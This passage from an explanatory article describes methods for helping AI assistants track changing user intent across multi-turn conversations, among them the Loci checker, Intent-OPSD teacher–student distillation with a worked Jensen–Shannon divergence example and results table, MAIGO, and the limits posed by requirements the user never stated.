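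Llama was worse than Loci at finding Llama's mistakes. In the games, Loci recovered in 41% fewer turns than a version that used Llama to rank its own suspect interpretations. This is another reason to have something other than the original model check a plan.

Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and what the user wants must not change. It also starts only after a visible failure. The workshop user approved the budget, so nothing would have triggered it until the remote staff were mentioned.

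### Training a student to match a better-informed teacher

Training could remove the need for a separate checker. Chen and colleagues' method, Intent-OPSD, builds on the observation that models do much better when they get a whole task at once. It uses two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher, which never changes, sees the complete task in one message. The student sees the whole conversation and learns to answer as the teacher would.

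The onion problem described earlier shows how this works. The user needs four bags, suggests two and then rejects the suggestion. Training proceeds in these steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher the task that is still in force, with four bags and no mention of two. If the user had accepted the change, the teacher would get the version with two bags.
2. They keep a task for training only if the teacher solves both versions.
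3. The student reads the conversation, including the rejected suggestion, and writes a final answer.
4. At each point in that answer, both copies assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own.
5. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The method measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the teacher's set of probabilities, q is the student's and m is the average of the two, then

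JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m).

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same. Suppose that, at the point where the answer gives the number of bags, the teacher assigns "4" a probability of 95% and "2" a probability of 5%, while the student assigns them 60% and 40%. The divergence is about 0.10. If training moves the student to 90% and 10%, it drops to about 0.005. The method averages the divergence over the whole answer and over four kinds of conversation: those with no interruption, with neutral questions, with an accepted change, and with a rejected change.

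This gives the student much more detailed feedback than marking its answer right or wrong. It doesn't penalise the student for its earlier replies, so the student learns to recover from bad guesses more directly than it learns to avoid them. After training, the student runs on its own.

Chen and colleagues trained four open models this way. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks for comparison.

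| Conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Neutral questions | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Change accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Change rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Average | 40.3 | 47.4 | 51.1 |

The average gain of 10.8 points is encouraging, but the method helped least with rejected changes, the problem that motivated it. The gap between uninterrupted conversations and those with a rejected change grew from about 15 points to 21. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's accuracy after a rejected change fell from 38% to 23%. The training seems to have taught the models more about assembling a task from pieces than about ignoring a suggestion the user had rejected. Gains by task were 21.5 points for function calls, 12.2 for database queries, 7.6 for arithmetic and 2.0 for programming.

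MAIGO uses a similar teacher but also trains the replies in the middle of the conversation. For those replies, the teacher receives only the user's messages so far, so the student learns to reply as if its own earlier guesses weren't in the conversation. For the final answer, the teacher also receives the complete task. Qwen2.5-7B's average on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8 to 66.1, while its average on tasks given in full fell only from 79.3 to 78.6. Without training on the middle replies, the average on tasks given in pieces reached only 61.6, which suggests that preventing bad guesses helps beyond learning to recover from them.

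Zheng and colleagues compared MAIGO with the reinforcement learning method from *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), which scored 57.6 on the same test. That method rewards whole answers rather than guiding each word, and it uses the model's stronger performance on the complete task as a reference point. Zheng and colleagues ran the comparison themselves with a short training budget, so the older method might do better under other conditions. The gains from Intent-OPSD and MAIGO aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different tests.

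### What the user never said

All these methods depend on the information being in the conversation. Before the workshop user mentions the remote staff, even a perfect restatement of their messages mentions only a workshop, a limit of 20,000 and "sounds good". An assistant that starts again from that restatement still has to guess about travel, and may well make the same guess.

The training methods have the same limit because their teachers need a complete task. If the teacher were given only "a staff workshop under 20,000", it would also have to guess, and the student would learn to copy the guess. Liu and colleagues suggest using a person's past conversations to fill such gaps. Records of earlier workshops might show that this user normally counts fares toward the limit. Including fares would then be a better default, but the user might still want something different this time.

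Rewriting can even add an unstated assumption. The Mediator writes in the user's voice, so the assistant cannot distinguish the Mediator's additions from the user's real requirements. If the Mediator added "excluding travel", the assistant would follow that as an instruction, and the user might never see it. Showing the rewritten request to the user first would reduce this risk.

Restating the task becomes much more useful once the user has mentioned the 15 remote staff. A complete request would include both the budget limit and the fares, so the assistant could plan around them. But if the user has already paid 8,000 for the venue, the restatement has to include that too, and the only record of the payment may be in the assistant messages that a reset would remove.
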